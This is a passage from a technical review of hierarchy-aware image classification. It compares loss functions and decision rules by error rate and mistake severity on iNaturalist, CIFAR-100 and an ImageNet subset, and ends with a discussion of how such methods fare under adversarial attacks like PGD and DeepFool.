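- A geometric loss makes the weights for a broad category point in the same direction as the sum of the weights for the classes beneath it.

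Garg and colleagues trained versions without some of these parts to see which ones mattered. On CIFAR-100, adding only the consistency loss reduced the severity of mistakes from 2.37 to 2.36. Adding the geometric loss as well reduced it to 2.24, and the full method reached 2.22. On iNaturalist, the photographs of living things, the consistency loss alone gave about two-fifths of the full method's improvement.

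### Gains and losses in accuracy

Garg and colleagues ran all of these methods with the same code. Each cell gives the error rate, the average height of the mistakes and the average height over all images. The two averages differ because extra mild mistakes can lower the average over mistakes alone.

| Method | iNaturalist | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.4% / 2.39 / 0.87 | 30.6% / 7.05 / 2.16 |
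| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.1 | 41.5% / 2.41 / 1.00 | 30.7% / 7.00 / 2.15 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.6 | 45.5% / 2.24 / 1.02 | 34.5% / 6.73 / 2.32 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 41.7% / 2.32 / 0.97 | 30.5% / 7.05 / 2.15 |
| Soft labels, β = 4 | 74.7% / 1.82 / 1.36 | 39.0% / 6.60 / 2.57 |
| Least expected cost | 36.5% / 2.33 / 0.85 | 30.7% / 6.99 / 2.14 |
| Hierarchy-aware features | 36.4% / 2.28 / 0.83 | 30.5% / 7.03 / 2.14 |
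| Hierarchy-aware features, least expected cost | 36.5% / 2.25 / 0.82 | 30.6% / 6.97 / 2.14 |

The strong settings of the two modified losses made the average mistake milder but caused so many more mistakes that average severity over all images rose. The gentle settings had looked better in the original study, where hierarchical cross-entropy with $\alpha=0.1$ lowered severity on iNaturalist from 2.43 to 2.33 with the same 44% error rate as ordinary training. Garg and colleagues then found a better way to train the ordinary network, which reduced its error rate to 36%. The modified losses worked best with a different training procedure and stayed above 41%. The reduction in severity without extra errors seems to have depended on a weak baseline.

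Hierarchy-aware features reduced severity on iNaturalist by about 5% at the same error rate. Together with the least-cost rule, they reduced the total height of mistakes by 5.7%, compared with 2% for the rule alone. On CIFAR-100, the combination reduced it by nearly 5% and the rule alone by 2.2%.

On the ImageNet subset, no method achieved more than a tiny improvement without extra errors. Garg and colleagues attribute this partly to the tree, in which most classes have no other class within height 1. Even the mildest possible mistakes therefore have large heights, and the averages hardly change.

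The least-cost rule helps most with the answers ranked below first. On iNaturalist, it reduced the average height of the top five classes from 1.97 to 1.32, while hierarchy-aware features alone reduced it to 1.62. This matters if a person or another program considers several candidates. But the rule can fail badly when the probabilities are unreliable. It raised the error rate on the ImageNet subset from 39% to 83% when applied to the network with soft labels at $\beta=4$.

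These results matter to anyone who wants to group classes by harm instead of by kind. Bertinetto and colleagues tested a shuffled hierarchy and warn that the data may limit how well a network can learn arbitrary preferences. Karthik and colleagues also shuffled the classes, but their rule still greatly improved the ranking of alternatives because it doesn't require the network to learn the hierarchy. Therefore, if two things look alike but differ greatly in the harm they can do, adjusting the decision is likely to work better than retraining the features.

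### Milder errors under attack

All the gains in the last table are on unaltered photographs. Bertinetto and colleagues speculated that the tension between accuracy and mild mistakes might be related to the known tension between accuracy and robustness, but they did not test this with adversarial attacks.

Ma and colleagues provide the closest test. They combined adversarial training with a loss that adds the ordinary loss for the class to the ordinary loss for its group. For a class $y$ in group $z$, this works out as

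$$L=-\ln p(y\mid z)-2\ln p(z),$$

which is hierarchical cross-entropy with two levels and double weight on the choice of group. On CIFAR-100, it gave no better hierarchical robustness than adversarial training alone.

When the costs come from a tree, the least-cost rule has a weakness that follows from its own theorem: it must return a distant class once an attack gives that class a probability above 0.5. PGD probably often gets this far, because it doesn't stop when the predicted class first changes.

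The rule might work better against DeepFool, which stops when two classes are nearly tied. Suppose DeepFool moves an image of a beagle just across the border to "truck" and leaves probabilities of 0.36 for truck, 0.35 for beagle and 0.29 for foxhound. With the costs from the earlier example, the rule answers "beagle" and undoes the attack. But an attacker who knew about the rule could keep changing the image until "truck" passed 0.5.
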